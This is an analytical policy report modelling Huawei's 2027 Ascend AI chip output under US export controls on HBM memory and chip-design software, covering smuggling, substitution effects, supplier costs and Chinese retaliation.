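Huawei's Ascend 950DT uses two logic dies and four stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Suppose Huawei has 5 million dies, 2 million stacks and plenty of packaging capacity. The dies are enough for 2.5 million chips but the stacks for only 500,000, so more dies would not increase output. If 80% of packages work, Huawei gets 400,000 working chips, and another million stacks would add 200,000.

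An assessor can't estimate the effect of each control separately and add the results, because a control on an input that Huawei has in surplus doesn't reduce the number of chips it can make until the surplus is gone.

### Logic dies

Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and newer nodes at the end of 2025. They expected 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SMIC takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into packaged Ascend chips, compared with about three at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware. Chips finished in 2027 therefore come from wafers started between about May 2026 and April 2027. If capacity grows steadily, SMIC can start about 690,000 wafers in that period.

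A wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 mm², the size used in the Ascend 950. If 35% of them work, as Epoch AI's yield assumption implies, each wafer supplies about 50 good dies, enough for 25 chips at two dies each. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. With an 80% packaging yield, making that many chips requires 2.7 million good dies, or about 54,000 wafers, which is only a tenth of SMIC's advanced capacity.

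The yield is the weakest part of this calculation because SMIC doesn't publish it. The 35% figure assumes that 70% of SMIC's much smaller phone processors work. If only 50% do, the yield for 400 mm² dies falls to about 13%, and Huawei needs more than two and a half times as many wafers to make the same number of chips.

The capacity estimate also combines several processes. The Ascend 950 and 960 use SMIC's N+3 process, and Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970 to use the newer N+4. If SMIC can run N+3 on only half of its advanced lines, Huawei needs twice as large a share of those lines as it would if all of them could run N+3.

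Other evidence suggests capacity could be higher. Huawei is building its own factories, which Patel and colleagues thought might together outproduce SMIC by 2026. SMIC may also be able to expand by using machines it imported for older chips. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes an overhead track that carries wafers between an SMIC plant on the Entity List and a neighbouring one that can still import many tools.

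Huawei also had a stock of 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC, but Patel and colleagues expected it to run out by mid-2026, so the model for 2027 leaves it out. In October 2024, *Fab Whack-A-Mole* described the TSMC supply as small compared with SMIC's production of Ascend dies. Less than a year later, the same research firm concluded that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the TSMC dies. Anyone who relied on the earlier judgement would have attributed chips made by TSMC to SMIC.

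### Published estimates of Huawei's output

| Source | Year | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 chips | Supply of dies and memory |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 chips | Supply of dies and memory |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 chips | Chinese HBM only |
| Bloomberg | 2026 | 600,000 Ascend 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies for all models | People familiar with Huawei's plans |
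| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents | Sum of each source of memory |
| Institute for Progress | 2026 | 62,000–160,000 B300-equivalents | Not stated |
| Epoch AI | 2028 | About 1 million H100-equivalents | Chinese HBM only |

IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* repeats Bloomberg's figures, which are easy to misread because they count dies rather than chips. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies make at most 800,000 chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips would require at least 3 million dies, so Huawei has either raised its plans since Bloomberg's report or will fall short of that estimate. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips.

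The Hudson Institute cites the estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. If one B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, that estimate equals 155,000–400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's figure.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is five times as high as the forecast that Patel and colleagues made in September 2025, although the two nearly agree on how many chips Chinese HBM can supply. Epoch AI adds:

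- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which probably don't use HBM
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs with stockpiled Korean memory, some of which smuggling in 2025 had freed up
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with newly smuggled memory

The 950PR accounts for most of the difference. Patel and colleagues considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models and for serving them on a large scale, but Huawei designed a chip around it. Faced with a shortage of HBM, Huawei kept up the number of chips it made by reducing the quality of half of them, a response that forecasts based only on HBM leave out.

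### Inputs for 2027

The model below covers Huawei because its supply is better documented than other Chinese designers'. It uses the 950DT as the standard HBM chip. The Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, should be twice as fast. If it also needs twice as many dies and HBM stacks, Huawei will make fewer chips than the model estimates, but their total computing power will be the same.

| Input for 2027 | Low | High | Basis |
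|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC wafers for Ascend chips | 104,000 | 240,000 | 15% of capacity; 20,000 a month |
| Working logic dies | 5.2 million | 12 million | 50 per wafer |
| CXMT's HBM stacks | 1.8 million | 6.4 million | Expansion a year late; expansion on time |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's stacks | 70% | 70% | Epoch AI |
| Wuhan Xinxin's stacks, all for Huawei | 0.2 million | 0.6 million | A tenth of CXMT's output, as Epoch AI assumes |
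| Smuggled stacks | 0.4 million | 1.6 million | Epoch AI's estimate for 2026; four times that |
| Packaging yield | 80% | 80% | Epoch AI |

Patel and colleagues thought Ascend production would need at most 20,000 wafers a month. The low figure of 15% allows for competition from phone processors and other AI chips. Cambricon alone aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and it depends on SMIC too.

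The smuggling figures are the least certain. Epoch AI derived its estimate from unexplained revenue at two companies in Samsung's supply chain, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result speculative. The high figure is an assumption based on reports that Huawei has told customers the 960DT will mostly use Korean memory.

There is no good public figure for China's packaging capacity. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei will package about 940,000 chips with HBM in 2026, of which 750,000 will work. Packaging far more than 940,000 would require new lines.

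The model also includes an assumed 750,000 Huawei chips without HBM, the same number as in 2026. These chips use 1.9 million logic dies, which leaves enough dies for 1.7–5.1 million chips with HBM before packaging losses.

### Four cases

The low end of each range uses all the low inputs, and the high end uses all the high ones. The ranges show what the assumptions allow and aren't confidence intervals. Total computing power includes the 750,000 chips without HBM.

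| Case for 2027 | Stacks for Huawei | Finished HBM chips | Total H100-equivalents | Scarcest input | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules as they are | 1.8–6.7 million | 370,000–1.3 million | 570,000–1.1 million | HBM | – |
| No further foreign HBM | 1.4–5.1 million | 290,000–1.0 million | 520,000–900,000 | HBM | Number, and quality of the best chips |
| CXMT's yield reaches 70% | 4.3–15.1 million | 860,000–3.0 million | 810,000–1.9 million | HBM, then packaging or logic | Number |
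| Full EDA cut-off | 1.8–6.7 million | 370,000–1.3 million | 570,000–1.1 million | HBM | Timing of later chips |

Under the current rules, Huawei's computing output could fall in 2027 even if CXMT makes more HBM than in 2026. The Korean HBM stockpile supplied hundreds of thousands of chips in 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to be empty by the end of that year. In the low case, total output drops from 880,000 H100-equivalents to 570,000. Huawei admits that supply can't keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

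Memory is the scarcest input unless HBM supply is at the high estimate and wafer supply is at the low one. Huawei would then run out of both at about the same time. If SMIC's yield is only 13%, logic dies become the limit sooner. At that yield, Huawei would need 40% of SMIC's advanced wafers at the high end of this case.

**No further foreign HBM.** Stopping all HBM smuggling would leave Huawei with 80,000 to 320,000 fewer AI chips that use HBM. Huawei could turn some of the unused logic dies into chips with slower memory, like the 950PR. The total number of AI chips might then barely fall, and the loss would mainly be in how fast they generate responses for users. The 960DT would be affected most, because CXMT's HBM3E performs more like Korean HBM3.

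**If CXMT's yield reached 70%**, matching SK hynix's, it would get about 46 stacks from each wafer instead of 16. That would add between 490,000 and 1.7 million Huawei chips, five to six times as many as smuggling provides. Preventing CXMT from improving its yield therefore matters more than stopping smuggling, provided that controls on tools are what keeps the yield low. CXMT can't reach 70% immediately, so these figures overstate what better yields could add in 2027.

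Packaging and logic dies also start to matter here. At the high end, Huawei would have to package about 3.8 million HBM chips, four times as many as in 2026. If it also got only 15% of SMIC's wafers, it would have enough logic dies to finish only 1.3 million HBM chips. That is no more than it could make without the better yield, so it could use almost none of the extra memory.

Even 1.9 million H100-equivalents is 8% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. HBM controls greatly affect how much computing power China can build for itself, but have little effect on the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's.

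HBM will also affect that ratio less over time. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese memory makers can supply to Huawei in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. In an extreme case that Epoch AI tested for 2028, Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese suppliers, for more than $40 billion, and still produces only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

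### Would a design software ban reduce output?

The usual argument that EDA controls will have little effect is based on what Chinese factories can make. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at 5 nm-class processes or older until at least the end of the decade. If that's right, a ban on software for designing GAAFET chips wouldn't reduce SMIC's output of AI chips before then.

A ban on software for 7 nm design affects chips that SMIC can make, but it can't stop production of finished designs. Once SMIC has the masks, it can keep printing the same chip without the design software. However, if engineers find a fault in the first version and no longer have working tools, they may have to sell a slower product or abandon the chip.

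Huawei plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Because a wafer takes eight months to become a packaged chip, SMIC had to start wafers for the 960DT by about July 2026 and must start those for the 960PR by about January 2027. A cut-off at the beginning of 2027 would come too late to affect either design much, but it would fall in the middle of work on the Ascend 970, whose wafers must start in early 2028 for a launch late that year.

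Huawei already has no legal access to American tools, so the extra delay to the 970 would probably be small. Firms that still buy their software legally could face longer delays. Suppose a designer planned to start producing a 7 nm chip in early 2028 and had no usable old copy of the American tools. If it had to wait for a complete Chinese toolset, which is estimated to arrive between late 2028 and late 2030, its chip would be roughly one to three years late.

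Such a delay lowers the quality of China's chips more than their number. The memory reserved for the late chip can go into an older design, so China still makes about as many chips, but they are slower. If the 970 were a year late, Huawei would spend that year selling chips half as fast as the 970 is planned to be.

Poorer design software could also make dies larger and so reduce the number that work. While HBM supply limits output, even an 18% loss of logic dies would raise Huawei's costs without reducing the number of chips it could make. The same loss would matter much more if CXMT's yield reached 70%. A software ban would therefore reduce output more as Chinese memory improves.

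The best reply to the argument is that a full EDA ban would cover Chinese companies that design chips at home and have them made abroad, using processes no Chinese factory can match. According to Patel and colleagues, Xiaomi and Oppo use TSMC for their phone processors, which leaves more of SMIC's capacity for AI chips. If these firms could no longer design for TSMC's newest nodes, they might fall back on older designs at SMIC and take up some of that capacity.

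The effect on capacity could be large. Under Epoch AI's yield assumption, SMIC gets about 320 working phone processors of 137 mm² from a wafer. Ten million of them would require 31,000 wafers, which could otherwise supply about 780,000 Ascend 950s before packaging losses. But phone makers could buy finished processors from Qualcomm or MediaTek, as they do now for many models, and SMIC would then lose no capacity for AI chips. As long as memory is scarcer than logic, Huawei could also give up some wafers without making fewer AI chips.

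Foreign foundries also matter for Huawei's larger systems. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei used shell companies to obtain server processors and the switches for its CloudMatrix system from TSMC. A software ban could make later versions of these chips harder to design, and a shortage of switches would limit how many Ascend chips Huawei can link together. Better checks by TSMC would be a more direct way to stop Huawei from getting these chips through shell companies, since a shell company that deceives a foundry can probably deceive an EDA vendor too.

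### What bypasses both controls

Chinese companies can also get computing power from finished Nvidia chips, which need neither Chinese design software nor loose HBM.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Compared with Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
| H200s delivered to ByteDance and Tencent by August 2026 | 20,000 | 2% of Huawei's output in 2026 |
| The same companies' full H200 allowance | 200,000 | 23% of Huawei's output in 2026 |
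| Chips smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | 73% of all Chinese-made capacity (32–177%) |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 113% of all Chinese-made capacity |

The smuggled and rented capacity is a total at one point in time, so the table compares it with ChinaTalk's estimate of 904,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese-made chips. Comparing several years of smuggling with one year of Huawei's production would exaggerate the relative size of smuggling.

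**Licensed H200 sales.** The United States allows ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, but each had received only about 10,000 by August 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, attributes the shortfall to Beijing. To protect domestic chipmakers, Beijing wants companies to keep the chips outside the mainland and has told them they can use Hong Kong.

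In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-centre chips in China in its forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

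Beijing could reverse this policy much faster than CXMT can build production lines. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei can make 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026, and 200,000 H200s would match their total memory bandwidth. So a tighter HBM control could lead China to import more American chips, if the licences remain in force.

**Smuggled chips.** Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. Nearly 300,000 are documented in indictments and press investigations, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is within the range. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000.

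Estimates based on known smuggling cases can rise because investigators look harder, even if smuggling stays the same. Trade records offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At $40,000 per chip, the difference would pay for about 80,000 chips. The difference covers only one route, and servers contain other expensive parts, so it is better evidence that large-scale smuggling exists than of how many chips are smuggled.

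Renting computing power is the largest way around the controls and the hardest to measure. Cloud providers apparently don't share their sales to Chinese customers even with the US government, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

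A single contract to use chips abroad can affect Chinese companies' computing power more than a change in the HBM rules. ByteDance arranged to use 500 racks of Nvidia Blackwell chips in Malaysia, or 36,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware. They provide about 90,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, more than Huawei's data centre at Horinger. Stopping all smuggled HBM in 2027 would deprive Huawei of between 40,000 and 160,000 H100-equivalents.

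The Malaysian cluster is also nearly 120 times the licence threshold in the November 2026 rule. If BIS refuses such licences and can enforce the rule, China could lose more computing power in 2027 than it would under any of the HBM or EDA measures modelled here. ByteDance and others would then want more Chinese chips, but Huawei couldn't supply them without more memory.

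## Whether controls speed up substitution, and what they cost

A control that leaves Huawei with fewer chips in 2027 could still narrow the performance gap later if it gives Chinese suppliers customers they would otherwise have lacked. The evidence for this objection to controls is fairly good for chipmaking machines and weaker for EDA software. It is too early to tell for HBM.

### How a cut-off could help Chinese suppliers

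For decades Chinese officials pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, with little success because foreign chips were usually better. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue in CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that the controls changed this. A company that might lose its foreign supplier has a reason to accept a worse Chinese product, which gives the Chinese supplier steady revenue.

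The supplier also gets engineering help, because customers find faults that a developer working alone would miss. In 2019 the flash memory maker YMTC began replacing American equipment and formed new partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on the replacement.

The state pays for much of the rest. Shivakumar and colleagues cite an estimate of $150 billion in public funding since 2014. But funding alone was not enough to win over buyers, and Chinese-made chips met about 30% of domestic demand in 2025, far below the official target of 70%.

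The best evidence for the claim that controls speed up substitution concerns chipmaking machines. Chinese toolmakers had 10–15% of their home market before the controls tightened, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025.

But Chinese toolmakers' market share can rise without any extra sales. If Chinese factories buy $90 of foreign machines and $10 of Chinese ones, then cut their foreign purchases to $40, the Chinese share doubles from 10% to 20%. Chinese factories had stockpiled foreign machines in earlier years, so part of the recent jump may reflect the end of that buying. Shivakumar and colleagues also think the gains were probably in machines for older chips.

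### Chinese policy before the controls

The main reply, also from CSIS, is Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, which points out that a 2006 Chinese plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors and that a 2015 roadmap set market-share targets for chipmaking machines. China's national chip fund dates from 2014, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. The current series of American chip controls began later, in April 2018, with a ban on sales to the telecoms company ZTE.

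Allen found that research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. His market-share figures end in 2023, so they don't include the later jump.

Allen accepts that the ZTE ban made Chinese leaders and companies want substitutes more. YMTC started its replacement project before any significant control applied to it. But companies that want substitutes may still be unable to build them, and controls also take away foreign parts and expertise. Reinsch and Junusova report that BIS put Empyrean on the Entity List in December 2024, which restricted its access to American design technology.

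Chinese memory makers that lost access to American machines have fared very differently. American action derailed JHICC, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Memory-Chip Challenger Faces A Test* (2026), and the company remains far behind in HBM. YMTC is also on the Entity List, but it has overtaken Samsung in China's flash market with a 38.5% share, according to Radar Digital's *Samsung and SK Hynix upgrade factories in China as YMTC advances*.

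One likely reason is that JHICC was a young company when it lost its suppliers. CXMT now looks more like YMTC, since it is large, profitable and has plenty of machines. Putting CXMT on the Entity List would therefore probably slow it down but not stop it.

### Design software before and after each control

| Control | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei put on the Entity List, May 2019 | Chinese vendors had 6.2% of the home market in 2018 | 11.5% in 2020 |
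| GAAFET software, August 2022 | 12.5% in 2022 | Just over 10% in 2024, by TrendForce's count |
| Temporary cut-off, May to July 2025 | Empyrean's revenue grew 21% in 2024 | 8% in 2025, 19% in the first nine months of 2026 |

The market shares for 2018 to 2022 come from Reinsch and Junusova. Growth was fastest after Huawei's listing, which gave a very large customer a reason to switch and warned everyone else. This fits the objection that controls speed up substitution, but the national chip fund had already backed Empyrean in 2018, and five-year plans had supported Chinese design software since the 1990s.

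The lack of growth after August 2022 is weak evidence against the objection, because few Chinese designers needed GAAFET software. Estimates of market share also differ by several percentage points. Reinsch and Junusova cite an estimate that Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens had 90% of the Chinese market in 2021, but Chinese vendors reportedly had 11.5% a year earlier, and the two figures add up to more than 100%.

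During the 2025 cut-off, an Empyrean marketing director said the company hoped to exploit its American rivals' difficulties to join the top tier of vendors (TechNode, 2025). The Wire China concluded that the ban had benefited Chinese developers. Any benefit to Empyrean was too small to stand out in its accounts.

A customer that can no longer buy American software may not buy Chinese software instead. Huawei acquired many ten-year licences for American tools that support designs down to 7 nm, according to Reinsch and Junusova. If it bought them before the US added it to the Entity List in 2019, they would all expire by 2029. Smaller Chinese vendors also lose sales to piracy.

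Reinsch and Junusova conclude that, in chip design, labour shortages and weak enforcement threaten American economic security more than Chinese substitution does. A companion report in their series found, by contrast, that American controls on chipmaking machines had "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to replace those machines.

The difference is consistent with Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, which found that Chinese industrial policy worked best in industries that needed a lot of capital, had a large home market (often with state support) or had no established world leader. Memory meets the first two conditions. EDA depends more on scarce experts than on factories. Its established leaders, Synopsys and Cadence, have decades of experience, and Empyrean itself has compared replacing them to asking carmakers to build rockets.

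### HBM before and after the 2024 control

CXMT broke ground on its first factory in 2017, and its first HBM samples appeared months before the United States restricted HBM in December 2024. Almost two years later, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, so there is no meaningful market share to compare.

The control gave CXMT potential customers. Chinese AI chip designers had relied on Korean memory, and some have since begun testing CXMT's. It is less clear that the control brought in new investment, since CXMT's prospectus doesn't mention an HBM project.

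A tighter control could backfire if it led CXMT to expand sooner, and the model of Huawei's 2027 output gives a rough idea of how much sooner. In the model, ending the supply of smuggled HBM would reduce that output by 80,000–320,000 chips. Bringing CXMT's expansion forward by a year would add about 640,000 chips, or 54,000 for each month. The control would therefore fail to reduce Huawei's 2027 output if it brought the expansion forward by six weeks to six months, depending on how many chips Huawei lost without smuggled HBM.

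Extra demand probably wouldn't produce even a small speedup in substitution now, because CXMT's main problem is making enough working stacks, and Chinese chip designers already want more HBM than they can get. A tighter control could still help CXMT by raising the price of HBM in China, which would make HBM more attractive to produce than ordinary DRAM.

### Evidence from an earlier control

Comparing dates can't show what would have happened without the controls. Chinese companies react to controls they expect as well as to those already in force, and the AI boom, the memory shortage and state funding all affected the same companies.

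Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, avoided some of these problems by studying a 2007 rule on goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS had planned to restrict 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. The economists compared Chinese firms that had imported the 59 restricted categories with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

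Relative to the comparison group, the affected firms' imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by almost 90%. Their research spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Among Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods, patent applications for related technology more than quadrupled.

This is the best causal evidence that controls stimulate Chinese research. It doesn't show that the research produced good substitutes, because patents are weak evidence of how well a product works or how many a company can make. BIS also kept the goods with the most military value on its list, so Beijing may have had reasons other than the controls to support work on them.

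### What the suppliers lose

In the first three quarters of 2025, Cadence earned about 13% of its revenue in China. On annual revenue of $5.3 billion, that comes to about $680 million. Reinsch and Junusova estimate that EDA companies spend over 30% of their revenue on research and development.

If Cadence lost all its Chinese sales and cut research in proportion, it would spend about $200 million less on research a year. Keeping research spending unchanged would take about 34% of its remaining revenue. The $200 million cut is close to the $270 million a year that all Chinese EDA companies together spend on research, according to Reinsch and Junusova, but small compared with the $4.6 billion spent by the industry worldwide. A ban would therefore be costly for Cadence but would not threaten its technical lead in the near term. Investors still took the risk seriously in May 2025, when shares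 in Synopsys and Cadence dropped sharply, according to Kharon, a risk analysis company.

While HBM is in short supply, the export control on it costs Samsung, SK hynix and Micron almost nothing, because buyers outside China want every stack they can make. Chip design software companies can't replace lost Chinese sales in the same way, since they can already supply every customer who wants a copy.

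Samsung supplied about 11.4 million of the HBM stacks China stockpiled. If each held 16 GB and sold for $15 per gigabyte, they brought in about $2.7 billion, less than a third of what Bernstein estimates Samsung earned from HBM in the third quarter of 2026. The control would cost Samsung more if it again had memory it couldn't sell elsewhere, as it did in 2024.

American toolmakers have kept growing in China, but they increasingly supply it from other countries. Allen estimates that the three largest companies' equipment sales in China were 1.1 times US equipment exports to China in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024. One reason for the shift is that some early controls covered only goods shipped from the United States. Such controls can move manufacturing jobs abroad without keeping the machines out of China.

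### Chinese retaliation

On 4 April 2025 Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets made from them. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo presents the requirement as a response to American technology controls, though it came two days after the United States announced sweeping tariffs.

Beijing announced much broader rules that October. They covered foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1% of their value, according to Tom's Hardware. The newsletter Geopolitechs reports that observers called this China's version of the foreign direct product rule. Other provisions extended restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones, much like the American Affiliates Rule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

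The October rules could have affected HBM directly, by requiring Korean and American HBM makers to get Beijing's approval for some of their supplies. According to China Policy's *Beijing tightens rare earth exports tied to semiconductors*, the rules singled out rare earths used to make DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, as well as advanced logic and flash chips.

China later suspended the October expansion. It also suspended part of a 2024 order on dual-use exports to the United States, until 27 November 2026, according to the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) notice *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025).

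Retaliation can weaken a control by causing it to end early. The United States withdrew the 2025 EDA restriction as part of a trade deal, and suspended the Affiliates Rule during trade talks. Allen argues that half-measures have most of the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits. The EDA cut-off is an example, because it gave every Chinese customer a reason not to rely on American suppliers but ended before most of those customers lost their software. Assessments of a control should therefore consider how long it is likely to last as well as what it covers.

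China also retaliated against the chip analysis firm TechInsights, putting it on its Unreliable Entity List in October 2025. If the listing makes Huawei's products harder to obtain and examine, the United States will find it harder to detect foreign memory in them.

A newer proposal, a Chinese draft rule dated 16 October, would require companies to get Beijing's approval before exporting certain Chinese flash and DRAM design technology (Downing, 7 December 2026, *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing*). The draft doesn't cover finished chips or drives.

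HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína korlátozza a memóriachip-tervezés exportját* (2026) reports that China's draft rule on exporting memory chip designs would cover designs that use wafer bonding, transfer at least 1.5 gigabits per second or store at least 8 gigabits per square millimetre. Exporters already have to register, although the rule is still a draft.

Samsung and SK hynix have reportedly licensed YMTC's bonding patents for flash memory with more than 400 layers, though neither has confirmed the terms, according to Radar Digital's *SK Hynix and Samsung license YMTC technology, says Nikkei*. The draft wouldn't stop them from making today's HBM, but it would let Beijing put pressure on the two companies whose HBM is most important for the American control to keep out of China.

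### South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands

Allies could weaken controls on HBM more than controls on EDA. Chinese designers use some Japanese and European software, but no allied company outside the big three sells a full set of tools for advanced chips. The United States depends on South Korea for HBM, and on Japan and the Netherlands for many of the machines that make it.

고 (2026) reports in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* that the MATCH Act could burden the Chinese factories of South Korea's Samsung and SK hynix, but could also help both companies keep their market power by slowing Chinese competitors. The final House text's exemption for existing foreign-owned factories would reduce the burden.

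SK hynix is also waiting for American licences to equip its plant in Dalian, China. It argues that more production there would help pay for its planned factories in New York, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Disputes like this could make South Korea less willing to help the United States investigate the distributors and packaging firms through which HBM reaches China.

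Japan has tightened its own controls, but they don't fully match the American ones. Japan could weaken a tool control by letting its companies replace American suppliers. Some Chinese customers already require toolmakers to keep American citizens out of their supply chains and to ship from outside the United States. One Japanese executive told Allen that his company would develop separate supply chains for the American-led and Chinese-led blocs.

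Japanese companies are also exposed to Chinese pressure. In February 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to 20 Japanese organisations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. Whatever the motive for the ban, the Japanese government has to consider the risk of similar measures before it agrees to new chip controls.

In 2019, the Netherlands cancelled a licence to sell SMIC an EUV lithography machine after the United States persuaded it to, and it later tightened its controls on other machines. According to Triolo, the Affiliates Rule then caused serious problems for the country in a dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based there.

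A control on hybrid bonding would test Dutch cooperation again, because the leading supplier, Besi, is Dutch and depends heavily on Chinese customers. If the Netherlands refused to join and the United States didn't apply its rules to Besi, CXMT could keep buying the best hybrid bonding machines.
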